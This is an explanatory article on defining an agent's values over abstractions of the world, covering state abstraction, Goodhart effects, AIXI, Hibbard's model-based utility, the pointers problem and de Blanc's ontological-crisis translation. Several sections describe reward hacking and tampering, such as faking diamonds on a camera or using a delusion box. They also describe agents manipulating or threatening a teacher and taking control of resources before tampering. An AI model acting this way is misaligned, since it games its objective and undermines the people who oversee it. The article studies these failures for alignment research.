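# Which abstractions of the world an agent's values should be defined over

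## What does it mean to define values over an abstraction of the world?

Decision theorists usually represent what an agent cares about with a utility function, which assigns numbers to states or outcomes, with higher numbers for the ones the agent values more. A cook's utility function might give a six-egg omelet a higher number than a five-egg omelet, and either one a higher number than no breakfast. The numbers are always assigned to descriptions of the world in particular terms. "Six-egg omelet", for example, leaves out the colour of the pan and the position of every molecule in the egg white. Decision theory, the philosophy of language and science, and research on artificial intelligence all address the question of which descriptions an agent's values can be defined over. The question matters because agents revise the terms in which they describe the world, and a goal that made sense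 in the old terms may have no clear meaning in the new ones.

### States, abstractions and models

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), which defines the world as the object of a person's concern and a state as a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed. A state is therefore complete only at the finest level of detail under discussion, which can be fairly coarse. If the question is which of a dozen eggs are rotten, there are 2¹², or 4,096, states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg in the box can use a smaller world with two states, rotten and good. Each groups together 2,048 states of the larger world, so the smaller world ignores distinctions between states but leaves none out.

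An abstraction is a map φ that sends every state *s* to a cell φ(*s*) and discards the differences between states in the same cell. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of an abstraction that tracks where the dishes in a room are and how dirty they are, but ignores the wallpaper. Economists also use abstractions. In Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole's definition, which Greinecker cites, the "payoff relevant" states of a game are cells in a partition of its possible histories, so players need not condition their choices on the number of sunspots.

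An agent also has a world model, which is whatever it uses to predict its observations and the results of its actions. For example, a commuter's knowledge of when the bus comes is a small world model. A world model's ontology is the set of states, objects and variables it uses. The commuter's ontology includes stops, routes and delays, while the mechanic who services the same bus has one that includes brake wear and oil pressure. Some of these variables are latent, meaning that the agent infers them and never observes them directly. People infer temperature from a thermometer or a chill, and another person's happiness from their face and tone of voice. A concept is a latent variable or category that an agent uses to think about the world, and people nearly always describe their values using concepts, such as health or fairness.

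### When an abstraction loses nothing

Suppose an agent has a utility function *U* over full states, and we want to restate it over an abstraction φ that groups those states into cells. The restatement loses nothing exactly when *U* is constant within every cell. Each cell *c* can then take the value *V*(*c*) that its states share, so *U*(*s*) = *V*(φ(*s*)) for every state *s*. If two states in one cell differ in utility, any single number for that cell is wrong for at least one of them.

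For example, a room might be described by three yes-or-no facts: whether the door is open, whether the light is on, and whether a person is present. This gives eight possible states. Utility is 1 when a person is present with the light on, and 0 otherwise.

| Door | Light | Person | Utility | Cell, by person and light | Cell, by light alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | on | present | 1 | present, on | on |
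| shut | on | present | 1 | present, on | on |
| open | on | absent | 0 | absent, on | on |
| shut | on | absent | 0 | absent, on | on |
| open | off | present | 0 | present, off | off |
| shut | off | present | 0 | present, off | off |
| open | off | absent | 0 | absent, off | off |
| shut | off | absent | 0 | absent, off | off |

Grouping by person and light gives four cells of two states each. The two states in a cell differ only in the door, which doesn't affect *U*, so the grouping loses nothing that affects *U*. A coarser grouping, with the two good states in one cell and the other six in another, would also work. Whether an abstraction is lossless depends on the utility function. If the occupant starts to mind draughts, the door matters and the four cells no longer suffice.

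Grouping by light alone puts two states worth 1 and two worth 0 into the same cell. An agent that earns a point for "light on" can switch on the lamp in an empty room, which raises its score from 0 to 1 but leaves utility at 0. One repair is to value the cell at a weighted average of its states, as *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) does for rewards. With equal weights, "light on" is worth 0.5. The average is accurate as long as the weights match the mix of states in the cell, but an agent that acts on the room can change that mix.

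Constant utility within each cell is enough for stating values, but not for acting on them. The two states in the cell "present, on" are equally good now, but they can lead to different outcomes because an open door lets the person walk out. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) describes the classic stronger requirement, bisimulation, under which two states may share a cell only if every action yields the same immediate reward from both and the same probabilities of moving to each cell next. If a grouping doesn't meet this requirement, predicting what happens next can require knowing the history as well as the current cell. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small decision problem in which merging two states makes both the rewards and the transitions depend on history, so no abstract version of the problem is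 faithful to the original. In the room, an agent that tracked only the person and the light would have to guess whether the door was open from who had recently come and gone.

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) bounds the value an agent can lose in one episode by treating each cell as a single state. The loss is at most *H*η_R + ½*H*²η_P, where *H* is the length of the episode, and η_R and η_P measure how much the merged states differ in reward and in what follows from them. The bound is tight up to a constant factor. Because the second term grows with the square of *H*, an agent that plans far ahead can lose more by overlooking the door than by making a small error about how pleasant the room is.

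### Why people value things under coarse descriptions

In principle an agent could avoid all this by ranking complete states of the world, but no human does. Savage called the ideal of choosing one policy for a whole life, in full detail and in light of every unknown state of the world, "utterly ridiculous", since people cannot plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. Instead, they pick out small worlds and decide within those. He could give no general criteria for selecting these small worlds, and suspected that the selection is a matter of judgment and experience. The theory of rational choice thus takes the abstraction as an input and provides little guidance on how to choose it.

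John Wentworth makes a similar point about values in *The Pointers Problem*. Someone ranking possible worlds cannot examine the worlds themselves, only pictures or descriptions of them, and cares about high-level things such as trees, cars and other people, not directly about molecules. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, and that this is why people can keep their values when their understanding of the low level changes radically. For example, when physicists replaced particles with quantum fields, parents did not have to reconsider whether they wanted their children to be healthy.

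Some decision theorists do not define values over complete states of the world. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski recommends a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker in which an agent assigns value directly to events, which are propositions such as "someone is in and the light is on". An event's value must equal the probability-weighted average of the values of the ways it could come about, but the agent never has to evaluate a whole world, and the framework does not even require that maximally specific worlds exist. This fits how people seem to evaluate things. The agent still needs a set of events to value, though, and a review published with the essay fairly objects that the essay only hints at a solution to the problem of ontology, since it does not explain what language the agent builds its propositions in or how observations should change their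 value.

An agent can have consistent preferences and still define its values over a bad abstraction. Savage showed that a small world can satisfy all his postulates of rational preference and still imply the wrong probabilities. He called such a world a pseudo-microcosm. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and a person values an umbrella at 9 units in the rain and 1 in the dry. A ticket that wins the umbrella if it rains is then worth 4.5 on average, and one that wins it if the day is dry is worth 0.5. If the person's small world lists "umbrella" as a single prize with a single value, these ticket values only make sense if the person believes rain is 90% likely. The error comes from giving the umbrella the same value in both kinds of weather. Savage thought there was little danger of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a sound small world, but admitted that he had no practical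 test that didn't rely heavily on the full world.

### Why the choice matters more as optimisation gets stronger

Suppose that ordinarily 95% of lit rooms have someone in them. An agent that picks among rooms as it finds them can then use "light on" as an excellent guide to whether a room is occupied, but it is a poor guide for an agent that controls the switches and the locks. Demski and Garrabrant describe the general effect, known as Goodhart's law: optimisation amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. In the variety they call extremal, strong optimisation pushes the world out of the range where the target and the goal were correlated, often with little warning, because weak optimisation stays within that range.

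The room example also shows how uncertainty can turn a merely wasteful abstraction into a harmful one. If the agent brings about one definite state, trying to keep the light on can never reduce utility, since every state worth 1 also has the light on. But suppose the outcome is uncertain and the occupant, left alone, stays in and has the light on four evenings out of five, so the average score and average utility are both 0.8. If the agent locks the occupant out and leaves the lamp on, the score rises to 1 and the utility falls to 0.

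Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove how general such reversals are. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy improves one and worsens the other. Over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, the only unhackable pairs are those that rank every policy identically and those in which one function is constant. Other unhackable pairs exist if the agent is restricted to finitely many policies, but intuition is a poor guide to which pairs these are. Their example is a robot that can clean any subset of three rooms. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable. If the third room is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the first two rooms scores higher than cleaning only the third but is worth less (2.5 rather than 3). In both cases the count ignores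 differences in the rooms' value, and whether this does harm depends on how large those differences are.

A proxy that tracks its target across a system's usual outputs can still fail under optimisation if it overrates a rare one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a system with three possible outputs, which it produces 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The proxy puts 60% of its weight on true acceptability and 40% on a spurious feature. It tracks acceptability across the system's usual output, but it gives the rare output the highest score, mainly because of the spurious feature, so hard optimisation moves the system to that output. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimising against a proxy in a synthetic setting where a fixed "gold" model stood in for human judges. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*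 (2026), gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the distance between the optimised system and its starting point, and then declined.

Not every flaw in a proxy produces that decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to the true reward makes every value wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so no amount of selection does harm. Errors matter when they affect the outcomes that optimisation favours. Treating occupied and empty lit rooms as the same is dangerous largely because empty lit rooms are so easy to produce.

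In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to convey for a very capable agent to be safe. One of their theorems grants the designer a lossless abstraction, a known partition of outcomes with true reward constant inside each cell, though they think it unlikely that this ever holds exactly. The designer must still convey a lot of information, because they do not know in advance which cells the agent will be able to reach and so must identify enough good cells to include a reachable one. If the agent can rarely reach any given cell, that number is very high. The theorem assumes that the value of one cell carries no information about the value of another, which is more pessimistic than real life warrants, since someone who dislikes one kind of blackout will dislike most others. A more hopeful result, "Goldilocks'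 Law", shows that under a mild condition even a proxy that carries very little information can improve on doing nothing useful, provided the agent optimises it only so far. A rough abstraction may therefore work well for a weak agent without showing how it will work for a strong one.

The room with the lamp has a fixed list of states and a single observer, but real agents can't count on either. An agent may replace its world model and find that its goal refers to things the new model does not contain, which is called an ontological crisis. A concept the agent values may also have covered several things all along. "Person present" looks like a single fact until someone joins by video link, and then the agent has to work out which kind of presence it cared about. Another mind may also divide the world into different concepts, so anyone who wants it to act on a person's values must first find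 what, if anything, in its model corresponds to that person's concepts. This is one form of the pointers problem.

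## Should values refer to observations, physical states or learned concepts?

Suppose a designer wants an agent to keep occupied rooms lit. The designer could define the agent's utility function over the readings of its light meter and camera, the physical state of the room, or a variable such as "person present" in the agent's learned model. The designer could also try to use the occupant's idea of what counts as being in a room, but the agent's model may contain nothing that matches it. Researchers have studied all four options, and each has a different weakness.

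### Observations

The best-known agent whose goal refers only to its inputs is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal definition of a maximally intelligent agent. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes an agent that acts in cycles, in each of which it takes an action and receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. AIXI chooses the action that maximises the expected sum of its rewards over the rest of its life. To predict future inputs, it considers every program that could have produced its inputs so far and gives each program *q* the weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. No computer could carry out the full calculation.

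AIXI's programs need not contain rooms, people or atoms. Any ontology they have is implicit in their code, and AIXI's goal depends only on the rewards they predict. If evidence leads AIXI to replace a program that simulates atoms with one that simulates quantum fields, the new program also predicts rewards, so the goal keeps its meaning, an advantage no other candidate has.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions over the history of actions and inputs. Some programs stop producing output after a finite time, and the designer must decide whether to treat this as a chance of death or as ignorance about what comes next. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can take a reward of 1 in every round, or try for 2 with a 50% chance that the interaction ends first. If each round counts half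 as much as the one before and nothing counts after the end, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. A designer could reverse that order by giving a high value to histories that end early.

The main drawback of a goal about inputs is that the agent can gain by manipulating them. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalised the problem with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) sets out their argument. Suppose an agent can average a reward of 0.8 by doing its task and 1 by using the box, and assigns probability *p* to the box existing. Using the box is worth at least *p*, and ignoring it is worth at most 0.8*p* + (1 − *p*). The agent will therefore use the box once *p* exceeds five-sixths, and it can raise *p* by exploring. Hibbard notes that the argument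 is not a complete proof, but it does not depend on how the agent makes its predictions, so a better world model would not prevent the problem.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this kind, includes a grid with a tile that lets the agent replace all its rewards with the largest number the program can safely handle, about 10¹⁶, which is far more than it could earn by following the rules. The demonstration illustrates the incentive clearly, but its programmers put the tile there on purpose, so it doesn't show how easily a real system would find such an opportunity.

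Hutter thought that AIXI would probably not "take drugs" in this way, because drugs lead to death and death cuts off future reward. He also predicted that a reward maximiser would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. His argument about drugs only holds if tampering endangers the agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a capable agent would first take enough control of its surroundings to secure its supply of electricity and spare parts, and would tamper once it was safe to do so. The paper compares the agent to a grizzly bear that learns where the trainer's fish come from and loses interest in the trainer's games. A less capable agent might never discover that it could tamper, and might instead associate high reward with doing its task.

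*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a grid world in which an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area, and can stick pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. The agent sees four tiles at a time, so it scores highest by covering all four with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. The fakes also block the agent's view, which is a drawback if it needs the camera to find its way. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can put the fakes on that one and keep its own view clear.

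The same paper shows that a reward based on the whole history of actions and observations can avoid the problem if some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the designer can reward the agent for following that policy. In the grid world, this means rewarding the agent only if it takes one step up, steps to the right and then stops. A designer can therefore define a good goal over observations in principle. But a designer who knows the right sequence of actions could program it directly instead of having an agent search for it.

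### Physical states

An agent whose goal is about the world itself can't achieve it by faking its observations. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) poses the problem of specifying an agent with vast computing power that would create as much diamond as physically possible. He chose diamond because it seems to have an exact definition, which avoids the difficulty of describing something as complicated as human welfare. He measures diamond by the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, counting any nucleus with six protons as carbon. Utility is the total time that such atoms spend in this arrangement. An early version of the page specified three neighbours instead of four, until a reader pointed out the mistake. Carbon atoms in graphite have three carbon neighbours, so an agent with the original goal could have made graphite instead of diamond.

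A correct definition of this kind is attractive because it covers diamonds that nobody will ever see, and because no false belief about diamonds can change how many there are. But it is difficult to give an agent this definition. The companion article *ontology identification* explains why AIXI cannot have such a goal. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict its inputs, and even if one of them contains a model of every atom in the room, there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in its code. A designer could ask AIXI to obtain pictures of diamonds, but it would then do best to take control of its webcam and supply the pictures itself.

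The article therefore describes a hypothetical variant, AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all simulated universes made of atoms as physicists understood them around 1900. In these simulations, a carbon atom is an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. This goal is exact as long as atoms are the most basic things in the agent's theory.

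In our universe, however, AIXI-atomic would find evidence of nuclei and quantum fields, and none of its hypotheses directly describes a universe with them. Its simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence would be a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent sees through its webcam. AIXI-atomic would then try to maximise diamonds in the imagined universe outside the computer, and it is not obvious what it would do in ours. According to the article, an agent that gives quantum universes zero probability behaves exactly like one that believes in them but values all their outcomes equally, so in both cases diamonds made of protons and neutrons do not affect its choices.

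Starting from today's physics would avoid this mistake, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet find something more fundamental. A sensible agent that learned nuclear physics would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons. The article calls this step "utility rebinding" and treats finding a general formula for it as an open problem, though in 2011 Peter de Blanc had proposed a way to translate utility functions between models.

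A goal about physical states can also fail long before the agent discovers new physics. A realistic agent couldn't model the world atom by atom. It would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it would change these descriptions whenever it found a more efficient one. According to the article, an agent would probably discover a better way to represent diamonds well before it discovered something new about what they are made of. In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, Paul Christiano called diamonds a good example but doubted that they were much easier than what people care about. If he is right, an exact definition helps less than it seems to, because much of the work is identifying what in the agent's model matches the definition.

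One suggestion in *ontology identification* is to restrict the agent's hypotheses to causal models, which contain variables and the links between them. A utility function could then refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. If the hypotheses were arbitrary programs, there would be no way to pick out that cause.

### Variables in a learned model

Bill Hibbard had already made a similar proposal, starting from the example of his own dogs. He cannot see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he evaluates it using his mental model of the dogs, though he built that model from observations. He does not want to deceive his own senses, because that would make his model of the dogs less accurate. Hibbard suggests designing agents with the same kind of motive.

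His agent trains until some time step *M*, following a temporary utility function that makes it explore and learn. It uses its history *h* of actions and observations to pick the single most probable model *q*, the one that maximises P(*h* | *q*)ρ(*q*). The prior probability ρ(*q*) halves with each extra bit in the model's description, so the agent prefers short models that explain the data well.

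At step *M* the agent switches to its permanent utility function. The designer has to write this function before anyone knows which variables the model will contain, so it starts out as a specification, such as a text description or a set of photographs. An algorithm then matches the specification to something in the learned model. Since the agent is usually unsure of the values of the model's hidden variables, it computes the utility of a history as an average over the possibilities:

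*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) *u*_q(*h*, *z*),

where the sum runs over every possible history *z* of the model's internal states.

Hibbard tests the design in a toy environment with three on-off variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. The new value of *s* is "on" if *r* and *v* differed at the previous step and "off" if they matched, except that 1% of the time this is reversed. The agent can see *s* and *v* but not *r*. It also has a delusion box that lets it replace both readings with any values it chooses. The permanent utility function is 1 if the agent sets an action variable *a* to the same value as "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

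During training, the agent gets good evidence that there is a hidden variable. Most of the time the two readings repeat a seven-step cycle, but two on-off variables have only four joint states and cannot produce such a cycle alone. If the agent turns the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually continues from where it would have been, so something other than the readings must store its position. Hibbard wrote a program to check 1,458 candidate models of the shortest workable form, and only the true rules and a copy with two inputs swapped fitted. With enough training the agent is therefore very likely to learn the right model, and the specification will match its version of *r*.

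The agent has to guess *r* to earn utility. Because *r* copies the previous value of *s*, an agent that keeps watching *s* can guess correctly every time. If it turns the box on for one step, it misses a value of *s*, and its next guess has only a 99% chance of being right. If it leaves the box on, the errors build up until its guesses are no better than chance. The agent's model predicts this loss, so the agent provably keeps the box off.

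In Hibbard's second example, the agent has to predict a variable that it can see, which takes a new random value every fourth step. It succeeds 87.5% of the time with the box off and 50% of the time with the box on, so again it does better to leave the box off. If the utility function rewarded predicting the reading instead of the variable itself, the agent could use the box to make every prediction come true and score 100%, so this change in what the goal refers to would reverse its choice.

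These are two small examples, and Hibbard does not claim to have proved the result for agents in general. The proof also depends on the environment being partly random. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so its utility function gives it no reason to keep its observations accurate.

A more serious problem is that the specification may match no variable in the learned model, or several. If two variables were hidden, for example, "the environment variable that is not observed" would be ambiguous. Hibbard accepts that every specification is a prior assumption about the environment. His more realistic example, a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, works only if the learned model contains both John Smith and something recognisable as his health. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists and does not discuss how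 it works. An agent that finds no match may fail, or may keep learning and try again later.

He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work, and adds that someone who knew nothing about an environment could not write a good goal over observations either. This answer is reasonable for people and buildings, which most good models of the world will include in some form. It is less convincing for a concept like fairness, since a model could predict a great deal without having a variable for it.

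A specification that correctly picks out a concept in the agent's model can stop working when the model changes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a model that represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a second model that represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches models, a reward function defined over these numbers will favour the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that foresees this may try to keep its old model unless someone updates the reward function to match the new one. Designers can remove that incentive by having the agent plan as if it will always use its current model. They still need a reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, because otherwise the agent can gain reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

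Even a correct reading of the model reproduces the model's errors. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that these will cause errors in the utility function, and recommends that the agent keep updating both the model and the utility function as it gathers experience.

### A person's latent variables

Hibbard's agent has a goal about a variable in its own model. If the agent is supposed to serve a person, the variable that matters belongs to the person's model, and that model may be wrong. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks what such a variable corresponds to in the world or in another agent's model.

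He represents the person as an ideal reasoner who has a causal model of the world and chooses actions to maximise expected utility. The utility function depends mostly on latent variables. The person computes only the parts of the model that a decision requires, so the utility function can include variables that they never estimate. For example, people can value the happiness of strangers they will never meet or think about. Someone may also hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life, without ever learning whether they are. Better eyesight or a faster brain wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because the data may not settle the question, as when a smiling face hides misery.

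People nevertheless value things themselves, not their estimates of them. Someone who wants their friends to be happy wants them to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are. Wentworth illustrates the difference with an AI that tries to learn a person's values by showing them pictures from different possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country few people pay attention to, and none of the pictures shows it. The person ranks this world about as high as a similar world without the genocide, though they would much prefer the second. They give low rankings to a few other worlds whose pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI may conclude that the person objects to mass graves appearing in the news, and so prefers killings that stay hidden. This conclusion fits all the rankings, which depend on what the person believed about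 each world, not on what was happening there.

Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions would avoid the pictures, but it would work well only if the person could foresee what each action would lead to. Some actions might not even make sense in the person's model, just as genetic engineering might not have made sense to a premodern thinker. Observing the person's behaviour has a similar limitation. People act on their estimates, so their choices do not show how they would act if they knew better. Their choices also do not show how much they value the happiness of people they cannot affect.

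If an AI is trying to help a person and adopts that person's model, it will therefore share the person's mistakes and predict badly. But if it uses a better model of its own, the variables that the person's values depend on may not be defined there. Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts, which a better model would not contain. He calls it a "type error" to speak of values actually being satisfied, because values take their inputs from a model and the world is not a model.

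That diagnosis is too strong for many of the things people value. Wentworth himself observes that the concept of a tree picks out a pattern that occurs all over the Earth. We can learn about other trees by looking at one, so even an alien with a very different world model could discover the pattern. Genocide is more like trees than like ghosts, because people die whether or not the victims appear in a photograph. The example only works because the person's estimate can differ from the facts, which requires the concept to correspond to something. It is difficult to say in general when a concept corresponds to something and what that something is, and several researchers have since proposed ways to find out.

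### How coarse can the description be?

A designer who has decided what sort of thing an agent should value must still decide how much detail to keep. Research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, offers precise answers. Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state, and the rewards. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman identified five ways of grouping states, which differ in what states must have in common to be grouped together. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, reports what an agent can safely do with each one. The table includes results for Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error.

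| What states in the same cell share | Does planning over cells give an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning over cells give one? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and probabilities of moving to each cell (bisimulation) | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action, under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action, under the optimal policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the value estimates may never settle |
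| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with a small grid in which each state has a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. The agent can move, raise the counter or change the colour, and the penalty for changing the colour rises with the colour number. The counter never matters. Colour affects the value of changing the colour but not which action is best. An abstraction that preserves the value of every action under the optimal policy therefore keeps X, Y and colour, while one that preserves only the best action and its value can drop colour. One that preserves only the best action keeps only X, and an agent that plans with it can end up with a worse policy. The coarsest abstraction that reproduces the right choices may therefore leave out information the agent needs to work them out.

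Bisimulation is the strictest of the five requirements, and exact bisimulation is often too strict in practice. The idea goes back to 1960 work on "lumpable" Markov chains. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* explains that these are random processes whose states can be grouped so that the current group is still enough to predict the next one. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) points out that when states vary continuously, an infinitesimal change in rewards or dynamics can stop two states from being equivalent. Two rooms that differ imperceptibly in brightness might need separate cells. Researchers therefore often group states that are close together, where the distance between two states is the difference in their rewards plus a measure of how differently they develop. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also describes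 the general problem of finding the smallest adequate abstraction as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

A more basic limitation is that these methods are circular when used to decide what an agent should value. All five require the rewards of the fine-grained states to determine which states belong together. A dishwashing agent, for instance, can ignore the wallpaper only because its reward does not depend on it. A designer who has those rewards has already defined values over the fine-grained states, and the abstraction only reduces the computation needed to use them.

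Leaving the rewards out doesn't solve the problem. Without them, a single cell containing every state trivially satisfies bisimulation. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes a similar problem in training, where a system that only has to predict its next abstract state from its current one can represent every state as zero and always be right. The paper proposes a method that avoids this collapse and can work without rewards, by looking for abstract states that contain enough information to make the history irrelevant. Such a method may find a good abstraction for prediction, but it need not keep everything that people value. For example, the abstraction can ignore a room's wallpaper if it affects nothing else in the room, even if the occupant is fond of it.

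Walsh and colleagues partly avoid this circularity by learning which variables matter from tasks whose rewards are already known. Their algorithm solves several of these tasks, finds an abstraction for each, and keeps every variable that matters in at least one. It then uses only those variables in a new task. People may do something similar when they use familiar cases to decide which features of an unfamiliar one deserve attention. The algorithm's guarantees hold only if it has been trained on enough tasks, and the variables it keeps may be inadequate if the new task is unusual. The method also assumes that the same variables describe states in the old and new tasks, which may not hold after an agent replaces its world model.

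## What happens to a goal when the agent replaces its world model?

When an agent replaces its world model, the terms that define its goal may have no counterpart in the new one. Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). The agent's utility function is still defined only over the states of the old model, so the agent can't compare plans until it works out what its goal means in the new one.

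De Blanc's example is an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move, so its utility function is a formula about the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Physicists have a quantum account of temperature, but the agent's formula doesn't include it, so the agent needs a procedure for deriving a new formula from the old one.

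A goal about the agent's inputs, like AIXI's, would avoid the problem, but de Blanc wants the goal to be about the environment itself. He suggests that programmers write a utility function for a simple ontology they understand, and that an algorithm translate it into other ontologies. In practice, the agent might assign probabilities to a family of ontologies, and the algorithm would translate the utility function into all of them before anyone switched the agent on. His paper works through two ontologies, an old one, O₀, and a new one, O₁.

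### De Blanc's translation method

Both ontologies are finite state models, which have a fixed list of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a next state that depends on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends only on that next state. Both the transition and the reading can be random.

Such a model, with *n* states, *m* actions and *s* possible readings, is completely described by *m* transition matrices and one output matrix. Each action *x* has an *n* × *n* transition matrix *T*ˣ, in which each column lists the probabilities of the next state from one current state. The *s* × *n* output matrix *A* lists the probabilities of the readings in each state.

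The translation is a map φ from new states to old ones. It gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states, so it is a matrix with one row per old state and one column per new state. The map runs from new to old because the utility function *U* accepts only old states. The agent converts a new state into old terms and then evaluates the result. The new utility function is *U*∘φ, which gives each new state *s* an average of the old utilities:

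*U*′(*s*) = Σ φ(*r* | *s*) *U*(*r*),

where the sum runs over the old states *r*.

De Blanc wants φ to meet three conditions. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning they differ only in those labels, φ should be an isomorphism, which matches each state to its counterpart. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism. He expects this last condition to matter in practice, because two models of the same reality should both resemble it and therefore each other.

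To find such a map, de Blanc also fits a second one, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. It need not be an exact inverse of φ. Together, the maps should let each model simulate the other, an idea he takes from bisimulation. For example, the agent can predict an action's effect in the new model by converting its current state to old terms, applying the old transition matrix and converting the result back. So φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ should be close to *T*₁ˣ. The old model should also predict the right sensor readings for new states, so *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁. The same conditions apply in the other direction.

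De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which says how badly a distribution *q* approximates a true distribution *p*:

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ).

It is zero when the two match. If the true outcome is certain, the divergence depends only on the probability that *q* gives that outcome: 1 bit for a probability of one-half, 2 bits for a quarter, and infinity for zero. To compare two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns, treating each model's own matrices as the truth and the translated ones as approximations. He then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

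Σₓ D(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + D(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ D(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹).

The second and fourth terms here follow the text of de Blanc's paper. His displayed formula has φ⁻¹*A*₀φ and φ*A*₁φ⁻¹ instead, which must be a slip because the dimensions of those matrices generally don't match. In his example, the first product would require multiplying a matrix with four columns by one with three rows.

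### The corridor

In that example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past either end. Its sensor reports whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the fourth cell has utility 1 and the others 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

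Most people would say the agent should now stand at the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc concedes that someone might prefer the cell one step short of the end, which is still the fourth from the left. Any other answer seems wrong to him.

He fitted the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that reduce the sum. The best of ten runs gave this φ, in which each column shows how one new cell translates into old ones:

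| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

φ splits the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells and maps every other new cell to a single old cell. For the original goal, *U*∘φ gives the five cells values of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent should stand at the right end, as intuition suggests.

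The sensor makes this an easy case. If φ matched the new fourth cell to the old fourth cell, the old model would predict a reading of "right end" where the agent reads "neither". It would give the true reading a probability of zero, so the divergence would be infinite. The readings therefore fix the positions of both ends but don't distinguish the inner cells from one another.

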